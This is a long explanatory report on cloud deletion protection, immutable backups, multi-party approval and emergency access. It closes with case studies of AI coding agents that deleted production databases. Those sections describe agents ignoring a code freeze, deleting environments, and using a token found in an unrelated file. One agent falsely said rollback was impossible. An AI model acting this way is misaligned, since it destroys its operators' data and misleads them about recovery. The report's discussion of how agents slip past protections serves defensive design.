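Google Cloud's manual says that Cloud SQL databases created with Terraform have protection on. For Memorystore for Valkey, a service that keeps data in memory for speed, Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance* lists Terraform as the only creation method that turns protection on by default. Some of Google Cloud's Terraform settings block only deletions made through Terraform. The setting for Bigtable, another Google database, stops Terraform from destroying the database, but a person could still delete it in the console.

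Providers probably turn protection on by default in the console but not in the API to accommodate temporary environments. Many companies run scripts that create a database, test software against it and delete it a few minutes later. If protection were on for every new database, those scripts would fail at the last step and leave behind databases that cost money. The drawback is that a script that may create and delete hundreds of databases gets less protection than a person who creates one by hand. AI agents usually work through command-line tools and APIs, so the databases they create will also start unprotected unless the request specifies otherwise.

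According to AWS's *deletionProtection*, delete protection is also off by default when a program restores a database through the API. A database restored after an accident may therefore lack the protection that the original had, just when tired staff are running unfamiliar commands against it. On Google Cloud, a clone of a Cloud SQL database inherits the setting from the original, but a read replica (a copy that answers queries and follows the original's changes) does not.

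To fill these gaps, companies have a central team write a template for a production database with protection turned on, and other teams build from it. Databases created without the template don't get this protection. An inherited Azure lock is more dependable because it covers anything later added to the resource group, however it is created.

AWS's permission policies cannot forbid the creation of RDS databases without deletion protection, although that would be simpler. A policy can attach conditions to a request, such as the database engine, the disk size or whether the storage is encrypted, but AWS's list of these conditions does not include deletion protection.

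Companies therefore scan existing databases to find unprotected ones. AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* describes a ready-made check that runs when a configuration changes and marks an unprotected database as non-compliant. The check also flags some servers in Aurora clusters, where protection is set for the whole cluster, so staff have to learn which warnings to ignore. Prowler, a security scanner, has a similar check. Deletion protection for Google's Cloud SQL has become part of the CIS benchmark, a published security checklist, according to Cloudaware's *6.9 Ensure Cloud SQL Database Instances Have Deletion Protection Enabled*.

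These checks make protection more common, but they can also create false confidence. A scan records whether the setting is on, but not who can turn it off, so a company could pass every check while all its engineers and the scripts they run have permission to turn it off. Prowler's advice goes beyond its own check by recommending a formal change procedure for turning protection off.

### A protected database and the permission to unprotect it

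Suppose a company keeps its orders in an RDS database named orders, with deletion protection on. An AI agent does routine maintenance under a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) called maintenance, which allows every RDS action. The company belongs to an AWS organisation, a group of accounts under common management, and adds this organisation-wide policy:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
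  "Action": "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:rds:*:*:db:orders",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalARN": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/database-admin"
    }
  }
}
```

The policy denies everyone except the database-admin role permission to modify the orders database. It follows the form of AWS's published sample policies. According to AWS, an explicit denial always overrides an allowance, so the agent cannot modify the database even if its own permissions allow it.

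Now suppose the agent wrongly concludes that the orders database is a leftover from testing and tries to remove it.

| Call from the maintenance role | With the policy | Without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete orders | Fails, because protection is on | Fails, because protection is on |
| Modify orders to turn protection off | Fails, because the policy denies it | Succeeds |
| Delete orders again, keeping no snapshot or backups | Fails, because protection is still on | Succeeds |

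Delete protection blocks the first call in both cases. Without the policy, the protection delays the loss only for the time it takes to send two more requests. The agent's role already includes every permission it needs, so it does not have to steal a password or exploit a flaw.

AWS has no condition for deletion protection, so the company cannot deny changes to that setting alone and has to deny every modification of the database. The drawback is that the agent can no longer enlarge the disk or change the maintenance schedule, and someone with the database-admin role has to do it. However, the ban also covers other dangerous changes. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* recommends also restricting who can change backup retention and public accessibility, both of which the denied action controls.

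A simpler policy that denies the agent permission to delete any database is better if the agent never needs to delete one. The policy above suits an agent that creates and removes test databases, because the agent can still delete any database without delete protection.

The policy names a single database, so someone must extend it whenever the company adds a production database. Hardy raised the same objection to lists of forbidden names. The company could instead apply the policy to every database that staff have labeled with a "production" tag. It would then also have to stop the agent from changing tags, or the agent could remove the tag and then delete the database.

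The agent can still do serious damage under the policy. It can delete snapshots that staff took manually, because its role covers every RDS action and the policy denies only one. If it has a password for the database, it can connect and erase every table. It may not need a password if the company uses the RDS Data API, which lets programs send database commands as web requests. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS Data API* lists separate permissions for that API, so a policy on ordinary RDS actions does not affect it. The policy also fails if the agent can take on the database-admin role. For an Aurora database, the company would have to deny changes to the cluster as well.

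### Scripts that clear the setting

The failures in the table's second column depend on the agent lacking a permission that many real scripts have. When AWS rejects a request to terminate a protected server, the error message ends with the instruction "Modify its 'disableApiTermination' instance attribute and try again." Classmethod's *How to handle situations when you can't delete unwanted EC2 instances* (2026) shows that the message was still the same in January 2026. A person may read it as a reason to check the server's name, but a program that treats errors as problems to solve can take its next command from the message.

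Teams also automate this step deliberately. *Work around EC2 Termination Protection in Jenkins Pipeline* (2020) describes a team that turned on termination protection and then found that Terraform could no longer replace its servers. The team had its deployment pipeline, the program that installs new versions, turn the setting off automatically. It reasoned that anyone who runs a deployment wants the old server gone. This is usually true, and the protection still prevented accidental deletions in the console. But it no longer protected against a mistake in the deployment files, which could affect many servers at once.

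Terraform's AWS plugin later did the same thing without a workaround. In a discussion on HashiCorp's forum, *Disable_api_termination not honored on destroy of AWS EC2 instance*, a user reported that neither the console nor the command-line tool would delete a protected server, but Terraform deleted it in 51 seconds. A reply explained that some users expected the setting to stop Terraform, while others wanted it to stop every tool except Terraform. The same user found that protection on a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, did stop Terraform. The plugin may have changed since, so a team that relies on either behaviour should test it on a disposable resource.

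Clean-up tools routinely remove delete protection. aws-nuke, which deletes nearly everything in an AWS account, has a setting that removes the protection from servers and databases before deleting them. A starter configuration on Code Climate turns this on for stacks and database tables too. This is reasonable in a test account, where unwanted protected resources cost money. Users keep the tool away from production by listing the account numbers it must not touch, along with words such as "prod" and "live" that mark an account as off limits.

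A company can put production and test systems in separate accounts, let scripts turn off delete protection freely in the test account, and give those scripts no credentials for the production account. This seems better than weakening protection everywhere to accommodate test environments. A blocklist inside the deletion tool is a useful second check, but it depends on someone having listed the right account.

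In production, a slower procedure is acceptable because deletions are rare. AWS Managed Services, through which AWS operates systems on a customer's behalf, requires a separate request to change a database's delete protection. According to AWS's *RDS Database Stack*, the request needs AWS's approval and takes about an hour. That wait is reasonable for a database that holds a company's orders, but someone who had to wait that long to delete each test database would soon look for a way around the rule.

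Companies that cannot restrict the permission can monitor its use. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, publishes a rule that detects any successful request to turn off deletion protection on an AWS database. Elastic advises treating an unauthorised request as a warning that someone may be about to destroy data. It also notes that every legitimate deletion of a protected database triggers the same alert, so staff need to know which deletions are planned. The alert gives staff time to act if the person waits before deleting the database, but a script can send the delete request within a second, and the database will be gone before the alert arrives. A compulsory delay between turning off protection and deleting the resource, like the one AWS imposes on encryption keys, would give staff time to respond.

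## Approvals and backups that no single administrator can override

If an administrator can turn off delete protection, so can anyone who takes over the administrator's account. Ransomware groups, which make a company's data unusable and demand payment to restore it, use this weakness to delete the backups too, because a victim that can restore its own data has much less reason to pay.

### Attacks on backups

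Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigates break-ins for affected companies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises its work in 2025, reports that ransomware groups targeted backup systems, login services and the software that manages virtual machines, and that attackers deleted backups from cloud storage. Veeam, which sells backup software, found that 89 percent of ransomware attacks in the year before its 2025 survey targeted the victim's backups, according to Computer Weekly. In those cases, attackers modified or deleted about a third of the backup stores. Veeam stands to benefit from alarming figures, but Mandiant's investigators describe the same behaviour.

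Other surveys differ on how well victims recover. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware. Of those whose data the attackers encrypted, 66 percent used backups to recover it, up from 54 percent a year earlier. A survey for Object First, a seller of backup storage, found that only 39 percent of victims recovered at least three quarters of their data, down from 57 percent. Both findings can be true, because a company that restores one server from a backup counts towards Sophos' figure even if it loses everything else. According to Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware*, only 16 percent of the organisations in the Object First survey had immutable backups.

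Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a large enterprise that used Azure. The attackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0501, were already inside the company's network when they found a non-human account with the highest administrative role and no second login factor. They reset its password and registered a second factor of their own. They then used the account to make themselves owners of the company's Azure subscriptions, copied the company's data out and began deleting the originals and the backups.

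Resource locks and immutability policies blocked some of these deletions, so the attackers removed many of the locks and policies and kept deleting. They used a new key to encrypt the stores that stayed protected, then deleted the key. However, Azure's soft delete keeps a deleted key for 90 days by default, which gives a victim time to recover it.

Azure requires a separate permission to remove a lock, but this did not help because the stolen account could grant itself any permission. Azure also lets customers leave an immutability policy unlocked while they test it, and an administrator can delete an unlocked policy. This may be why only some of the policies worked.

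### Immutable copies

AWS's S3 can make a file immutable with Object Lock, which has two modes. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that in governance mode, most users cannot delete a locked file before its lock expires, but anyone with a particular permission can bypass the lock. Their deletion request must also include an explicit bypass instruction, which may make a programmer reconsider. The web console adds that instruction by default, so an authorised person can delete a locked file there without asking for a bypass.

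In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user (the AWS account owner's login). The only way to delete the file early is to delete the account.

Object Lock protects individual versions of a file. If a delete request does not specify a version, S3 reports success and hides the file behind a marker, but keeps the locked version. The request can still cause an outage, because programs that need the file will fail until staff restore it by removing the marker.

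Customers who don't know how long they will need a file can use an event hold. The file stays locked while the hold is on, and releasing the hold starts a countdown of, say, 30 days. In compliance mode, this works like a soft delete that nobody can end early, because an attacker who releases the hold must still wait out the countdown. A legal hold has no end date, but it is weaker in this respect because anyone with permission to set legal holds can remove one immediately.

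AWS Backup, which collects backups from many AWS services, offers the same two modes for a vault, the container that holds the backups. In compliance mode, the lock becomes permanent after a grace period of at least 72 hours, and then even AWS cannot delete a backup before its retention period ends. During the grace period, the customer or an attacker can still remove the lock, so companies need to set it up well before an attack.

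| Copy | Who can still delete it |
|---|---|
| S3 file, governance mode | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| S3 file, compliance mode | Nobody, except by deleting the AWS account |
| S3 file, legal hold only | Anyone who may remove the hold and delete the file |
| Backup in a vault, governance mode | Anyone with permission to remove the lock and delete backups |
| Backup in a vault, compliance mode | Nobody after the grace period, except by closing the AWS account |

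Closing an AWS account can destroy its backup vault, but only after 90 days. AWS suspends the account for that period with the backups intact, and deletes them only if nobody reopens the account.

A company can also keep its backups in a separate account, so that a stolen production login does not work there. AWS recommends three kinds of account. Production accounts run the business, and a recovery account owns the backup vault. Staff restore and check the backups in a third, isolated account with no network connection to production, so that an infected copy cannot spread. For the recovery account, AWS offers a "logically air-gapped vault", which is always in compliance mode and stores the backups in accounts that AWS owns. This protects against a stolen administrator account, but to guard against losing access to AWS altogether, a company still needs a copy with another provider, as UniSuper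 had.

If customers encrypt the backups in such a vault with their own key, that key needs at least as much protection as the vault, because deleting it would make every backup useless.

The retention period also has to be long enough. Half of the intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations had been inside for 14 days or more before anyone detected them. If a company keeps locked backups for only a week, every copy might contain the attackers' changes. AWS advises keeping some backups that predate the earliest plausible start of an undetected break-in.

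### Cost, mistakes and requests for erasure

Immutable backups can be expensive, since a company cannot delete locked copies to save money. Suppose a database holds *S* gigabytes, *c* gigabytes change each day, and each backup after the first stores only the changes. Keeping *W* days of backups then takes about *S* + *c* × *W* gigabytes. A 1,000-gigabyte database with 20 gigabytes of daily changes would need about 1,600 gigabytes for 30 days. At an assumed monthly price of five cents per gigabyte, that is $80 a month, or $96,000 a year for a hundred such databases. The median victim in Sophos' survey spent $375,000 on recovery, excluding any ransom. Locking the data that a company could not rebuild is probably worth the price, though locking everything may not be.

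Isolated backups used to cost more because companies kept one copy in an ordinary vault and another in an isolated, or air-gapped, vault. AWS now promotes writing backups directly to the air-gapped vault to reduce this cost, although some kinds of data still pass through a temporary snapshot first.

Mistakes in the retention period are harder to fix. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a question on AWS's support forum, a user had accidentally stored a backup with unlimited retention in a locked vault. According to the replies, the only way to remove it was to close the account, which would delete all the other backups too. Customers can prevent this by setting a maximum retention period on the vault, so that AWS rejects any new backup job that exceeds it. They can also test their settings in governance mode first. Since nobody can undo a compliance lock after the grace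 period, it makes sense to restrict who can create one as carefully as who can delete a database.

Immutable backups can also conflict with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data, but a company cannot remove one person's records from an immutable backup. Other laws require some companies, such as financial firms, to keep some records for years in a form that nobody can alter. AWS had an outside firm assess Object Lock against such rules.

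For most backups, a short retention period resolves much of the conflict. The company erases the person's data from its live systems at once, and the locked copies expire a few weeks later. It must also keep a minimal list of erasures and repeat them after restoring a backup, or the data will come back. The UK's data protection regulator accepts that erased data may remain in backups for a time, as long as the company does not use it for anything else. Keeping erased data is harder to justify when a company locks its backups for seven years.

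Another approach is to encrypt each person's data under a separate key and delete the key when the person asks for erasure. This makes the data unreadable in every backup at once. But an attacker could make all the backups unreadable by deleting every key, so the company has to guard against mass deletion, for example with a daily limit and a waiting period.

### Multi-party approval

Immutable copies suit data that nobody should delete early. A company can use multi-party approval for dangerous commands that staff sometimes need to run. This software version of separation of duty lets an operation run only after people other than the requester have agreed.

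According to AWS, AWS Backup was the first AWS service to offer multi-party approval. It uses approval to control who can restore backups from an air-gapped vault. Approval doesn't control deletion, because nobody can delete the backups before their retention period ends. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* explains that the approval covers the creation of a restore access vault, through which another account can reach the backups. This is useful if attackers have taken over the account that owns the backups.

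The company has to form an approval team before anyone can make a request. AWS requires between 3 and 20 approvers, at least two of whom must agree to each request. The team becomes active only when everyone invited has accepted.

According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, when someone attempts a protected operation, AWS first checks the requester's own permissions and starts an approval session only if they are sufficient. It then emails the team's members, who read the details on a separate website and vote. Once enough of them approve, AWS checks the requester's permissions again before running the operation. AWS says this second check stops anyone who lost the permission while the request was pending. AWS records the approval in the customer's activity log.

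An administrator could defeat the approval requirement by resetting the approvers' passwords and voting in their names. To prevent that, AWS now emails each approver a six-digit code, which the approver must enter within ten minutes to complete the vote (AWS, 2026). The code gives little protection if the administrator also controls the company's email.

NetApp, whose storage systems many companies run in their own data centres, offers a similar feature called multi-admin verification. It can require approval for commands such as deleting a volume (a section of storage) or a snapshot. By default, approvers have one hour to respond, and the requester then has one hour to run the command. These limits matter because a copy that was safe to delete when approvers agreed may later be the only good one left.

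Microsoft's Resource Guard for Azure backups uses permissions instead of votes. A security team owns the guard, and the backup administrators have no permission on it. When a backup administrator tries to turn off soft delete, shorten the retention period or delete backup data, Azure checks for permissions on both the backup vault and the guard. The administrator has to ask the security team for permission on the guard, which the team can grant for a limited time. The team can keep the guard in a separate tenant, an Azure environment with its own logins. In an attack like Storm-0501's, a separate tenant would be essential, because an attacker with the highest role in a tenant could take control of any guard inside it.

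The approval rules need protection too, since otherwise an attacker could start by removing them. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) describes a feature of its data storage service under which a second person must approve changes to the approval settings and requests to turn off second-factor login. According to AWS, an administrator also needs an approval team's consent to change that team. Providers are also extending approval beyond deletion. AWS (2026) has added it to its payment encryption service, where importing a root certificate changes which other certificates the system trusts.

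A larger team of approvers makes approval easier to get but also easier to abuse. Suppose a request needs two approvals and each approver independently has a 50 percent chance of being reachable at night. A team of three will have enough people available half the time, and a team of six about 89 percent of the time. But a team of six contains 15 pairs of people who could approve a bad request together, compared with 3 pairs in a team of three.

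Approval teams also lose approvers as people leave or stop responding. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests that show which approvers still respond. Without such tests, a company might not discover that approvers are unavailable until it needs to restore its backups.

Multi-party approval suits rare commands much better than frequent ones. If a script deletes temporary volumes every few minutes, requiring approval for each deletion would either stop the script or lead people to approve requests without reading them. NetApp advises against using multi-party approval in heavily automated environments, and suggests applying it only to volumes that scripts do not manage, which staff can identify by name. It is less clear whether approvers notice mistakes even when requests are rare.

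Google has gone further in keeping people from changing production directly. In Zero Touch Prod, which Czapiński and Wolafka described, engineers can send commands through an intermediary program that holds the necessary permissions. The program checks each command against rules, can require a colleague's approval, and records what happened. This lets Google put approvals and rate limits in one place instead of adding them to every tool. But the intermediary has a great deal of authority and could be tricked into misusing it, which Hardy called the confused deputy problem. Its rules need the same protection as the systems behind it, because anyone who can change them without a second person can get around the approval.

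### Evidence that a person is acting

An approval from a second account adds little protection if the same person or program controls both accounts. Systems cannot directly detect who is using an account, so they rely on actions that are hard for a program to imitate.

The most common check is a fresh login. Before running a dangerous command, the user must enter their password and second factor again, even if they signed in that morning. This stops a thief who has stolen only a session cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. Kutscher reports that attackers collect such cookies to get around second factors. But a fresh login proves only that a person or program has just supplied the right credentials. Storm-0501 passed the second-factor check with a factor it had registered itself, and a program can pass if it holds the password and the secret that generates the codes.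 The codes that AWS emails to approvers have the same weakness, because an AI agent with access to an approver's mailbox could read them.

Among the organisations in Sophos' survey whose attack began with stolen credentials, 97 percent had second-factor login in some form. The survey included only victims, so it could not count the attacks that second factors had prevented, and the figure does not show that they are useless. Sophos suggests that many victims had not applied second factors to every system.

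A hardware security key gives stronger evidence. It is a small device containing a secret that never leaves it. A website sends the key a random challenge, and the key signs it only after someone touches the device. Software on the computer cannot imitate the touch. The signature also includes the address of the site that requested it, so the real site will reject a signature forwarded by a fake one.

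The touch proves that somebody was at the key at that moment, but not who it was, unless the key also requires a PIN or a fingerprint. It also doesn't prove that the person knew what they were authorising, since most keys have no screen. An engineer who touches a key many times a day to log in and publish code might also touch it when an AI agent on the same computer has triggered a request to delete a database. A prompt on a separate device that shows the operation and the target would help, provided that the engineer reads it and the agent cannot control that device.

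With temporary elevation, engineers have no permission to run destructive commands by default and request it when they need it, often for an hour. An engineer who needs it for one hour a week has it about 0.6 percent of the time, so a thief who steals the account at a random moment probably can't delete anything immediately. But the thief can request the permission too, unless the request requires a hardware key or another person's approval.

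Elevation usually applies to an account rather than a person, so any script or agent running under the engineer's login may gain the same permission during the hour. An hour is also a long time for a program. Atlassian's script did all its damage in less than half an hour. It is safer to grant the permission for one named resource, in a session the engineer's other programs cannot use, and to require a touch for the destructive command itself.

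### Break-glass access

All of these controls can hinder the response to an emergency. Approvers may be asleep, and the system they use to log in and vote may be down, as AWS's tool for editing its status page was during the S3 outage. Companies therefore need break-glass access (emergency permissions that bypass normal approval and leave a log for others to review afterwards).

Companies commonly keep two emergency accounts that do not depend on their usual login system, with the hardware keys in separate safes. Signing in to either account alerts several people, and the log is stored where the account cannot delete it. Staff need to practise using the accounts, because a key that nobody has tried for two years may no longer work. If staff use the accounts every week, the normal approval route is probably too slow, and reviewers will soon stop treating the alerts as unusual.

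An emergency account is an attractive target for attackers, so it should have only the powers that emergencies require. During an emergency, an engineer may need to restart a service, restore a database or block a stolen account, but will rarely need to destroy a backup or shorten its retention period. A compliance lock prevents even the emergency account from doing either. If an approval rule could leave a company unable to act, an outside organisation can serve as the second party. For example, NetApp's customers must contact its support staff if they need to turn off multi-admin verification and no approver is available.

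## AI agents that deleted production data, July 2025 to April 2026

In four cases between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted or reportedly deleted production systems, using permissions that people had given them or left accessible to them. As far as the published accounts show, no second person approved any of the deletions. The quality of the evidence varies. The owner of DataTalks.Club published a timeline of his own mistakes, and in the PocketOS case the customer and the hosting company published the same command. The evidence in the Replit case comes mostly from the customer's posts, and in the Amazon case from unnamed employees whose account the company disputes.

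### Replit, July 2025

On Replit's platform, an AI agent builds and hosts software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a Spanish university's blog. The app, the agent and the database all ran on Replit.

Lemkin declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing. The agent also had a written direction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). It then deleted the production database, which held thousands of entries according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which Lemkin described the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the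 deletion.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. He tried it anyway and got his data back, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have started over while a good copy still existed. Vanlightly uses this case and a similar one to argue in *Remediation* that agents need a reliable way to undo their work, because they may fail at the repair as well as at the original task.

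Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, so the deletion is not in dispute. Lemkin also alleged that the agent invented reports and user data to hide the loss, but this rests on his own account. Masad announced new safeguards, which Geeks Around Globe lists as separate development and production databases and a safer rollback. The separation suggests that the agent could previously reach live records from where it wrote and tested code. If so, the records were protected mainly by the freeze, which was only an instruction in a conversation.

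### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In early 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025. Engineers had left it to resolve a problem, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. According to The Decoder, a senior employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

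Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the report of a second AWS incident entirely false. Amazon also objected to calling the event an outage, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

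Amazon and the press reports disagree about whether the AI tools or the excessive permissions caused the outage, but both accounts include both factors. In a statement quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, which concedes that they were. The press reports also mention the excessive permissions.

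Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but the role doesn't explain why Kiro deleted it. If the employees' account is accurate, Kiro responded to a problem in a live service by deleting the environment the service ran on, which few engineers would do without asking a colleague. Amazon named neither the task nor the command in its rebuttal, so outsiders cannot judge how reasonable the deletion looked at the time. The company added mandatory peer review for production access, which is a sensible remedy whichever account is correct.

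### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. He used Terraform to manage its course platform on AWS. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving a different website to AWS with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he put the new site into the course platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep the two separate.

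Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file, Terraform's record of existing resources, was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform began building everything from scratch. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.

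When the agent unpacked the folder, it replaced the new state file with the old one, which described the whole course platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it would switch to `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates through AWS's tool. Grigorev let it go ahead because it seemed logical for Terraform to remove the duplicates it had created.

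That reasoning would have been sound before the files were swapped. `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the production database, its network, the load balancers and the servers. As at GitLab in 2017, a command meant for one target ran against another. The GitLab engineer could have checked the server's name, but this command contained no name to check. Terraform normally displays what it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips the confirmation.

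The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings, including 1,943,200 rows in one table of answers. The automatic snapshots had also disappeared from Grigorev's console, because the deletion request covered everything. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his bill, and within about 40 minutes AWS's staff had found a snapshot that he could not see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. AWS does not promise such recoveries.

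Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file started the problem, but the deletion also depended on a shared setup, an unprotected database and nobody reading the plan.

Grigorev turned on delete protection in both Terraform and AWS. This would probably have saved the database that night, though Terraform could still have taken the site down by deleting the rest of the infrastructure. He moved the state file to shared storage and began keeping backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program now restores the latest backup into a new database, runs a query to check that it works, and deletes the previous day's copy. This tests the backups continuously, which GitLab had failed to do. Because the program runs unattended, its permission to delete databases needs to be limited to those copies.

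The agent no longer runs any Terraform commands. It can prepare a plan, but Grigorev reviews it and types the commands himself. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) states that none of Grigorev's precautions changed how the agent worked, but Grigorev's post contradicts this. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev took responsibility for the loss and argued that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

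### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database on Railway, the cloud company whose soft delete now lasts 48 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor was the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and can block them or ask for permission.

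On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent decided on its own to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes.

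The agent then sent a single web request containing this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab prints the same request, so the command is the best-documented fact in any of the four cases. The request identifies the volume only by a string of characters, without the database's name or the word "production", so a person shown it would have had to look up the volume to learn what it held. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. Crane says it took nine seconds.

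The volume's backups seemed to have been deleted with it. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

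Someone who deleted the same volume in Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's staff knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained it to a customer who had asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. The employee added that the documentation described API deletion as immediate and permanent. Yet when Crane reported his loss, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

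### How Railway recovered the data and what it changed

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. A Railway marketer told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the ticket. Cooper and Crane both told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once the two were in direct contact. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday 26 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane dated 27 April and describes the recovery as apparently complete.

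Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure, whether or not the customer has set up its own. Abdelwahab adds that the API request had made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that they still existed when Crane concluded that they were gone. Cooper's statement mentions both kinds of backup but does not specify which supplied the restored data. Like Grigorev, Crane got his data back from copies that he could not see or restore himself, so they were of little use until someone at the provider found them.

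Within days, Railway changed the API so that volumes deleted through it remain recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May). Abdelwahab says that Railway also delays deleting the volumes' backups. If these changes had been in place on 24 April, the agent's request could still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane could have reversed the deletion himself.

The change does not cover wiping, which empties a volume without deleting it. According to Railway's database documentation, wiping a volume also deletes all its backups, so Railway recommends exporting separate copies. The gap soon affected another customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), who replaced a volume by accident on 7 May (*Production Data Loss*). Railway replied that deleted volumes had a 48-hour grace period but offered none for wiped volumes. Azure's locks have a similar weakness.

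Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server, which uses a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, to give agents a fixed list of tools. The tokens are short-lived, and users choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, and the server doesn't stop it from using a token it finds in a file, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

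After the incident, Cooper also promoted Guardrails, a feature Railway had released on 3 April. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, it could restrict only the creation of public domains and public network connections, so it would not have blocked the deletion.

### The dispute over responsibility

Crane blamed Cursor, but he blamed Railway more. He objected that Railway's API deleted production storage without confirmation, that Railway kept backups alongside the data they were meant to protect, and that its tokens carried full privileges. Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, though he acknowledged that the old API lacked the delay. Others faulted PocketOS for giving the agent so much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane replied, according to Information Age. He plainly had not meant to give the agent the token, but an agent that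 can read a computer's files effectively has every unencrypted token stored there.

Each side is partly right about the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. But Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, and Abdelwahab says Crane's token was the broadest type, covering everything in his account. Abdelwahab also concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. However, a project token limits where its holder can act, and Crane needed a limit on what the holder could do. A project token for managing production domains could probably have deleted production storage too. Crane's token was granted for one purpose and used for another, as in Hardy's story of the confused deputy.

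The case against Cursor is harder to judge. Crane quotes Cursor as promising in its documentation that guardrails can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. But his post does not say whether he was using Plan Mode or had set Cursor to ask before running commands. If he had let it run commands freely, Cursor would be less to blame. Tom's Hardware had seen no public response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

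Crane put off the question of the model's responsibility but stressed that he had paid for Anthropic's flagship. Chandler notes that Opus 4.6 had stopped being the flagship in mid-April, but this hardly affects Crane's argument that nobody could blame the loss on a cheap model.

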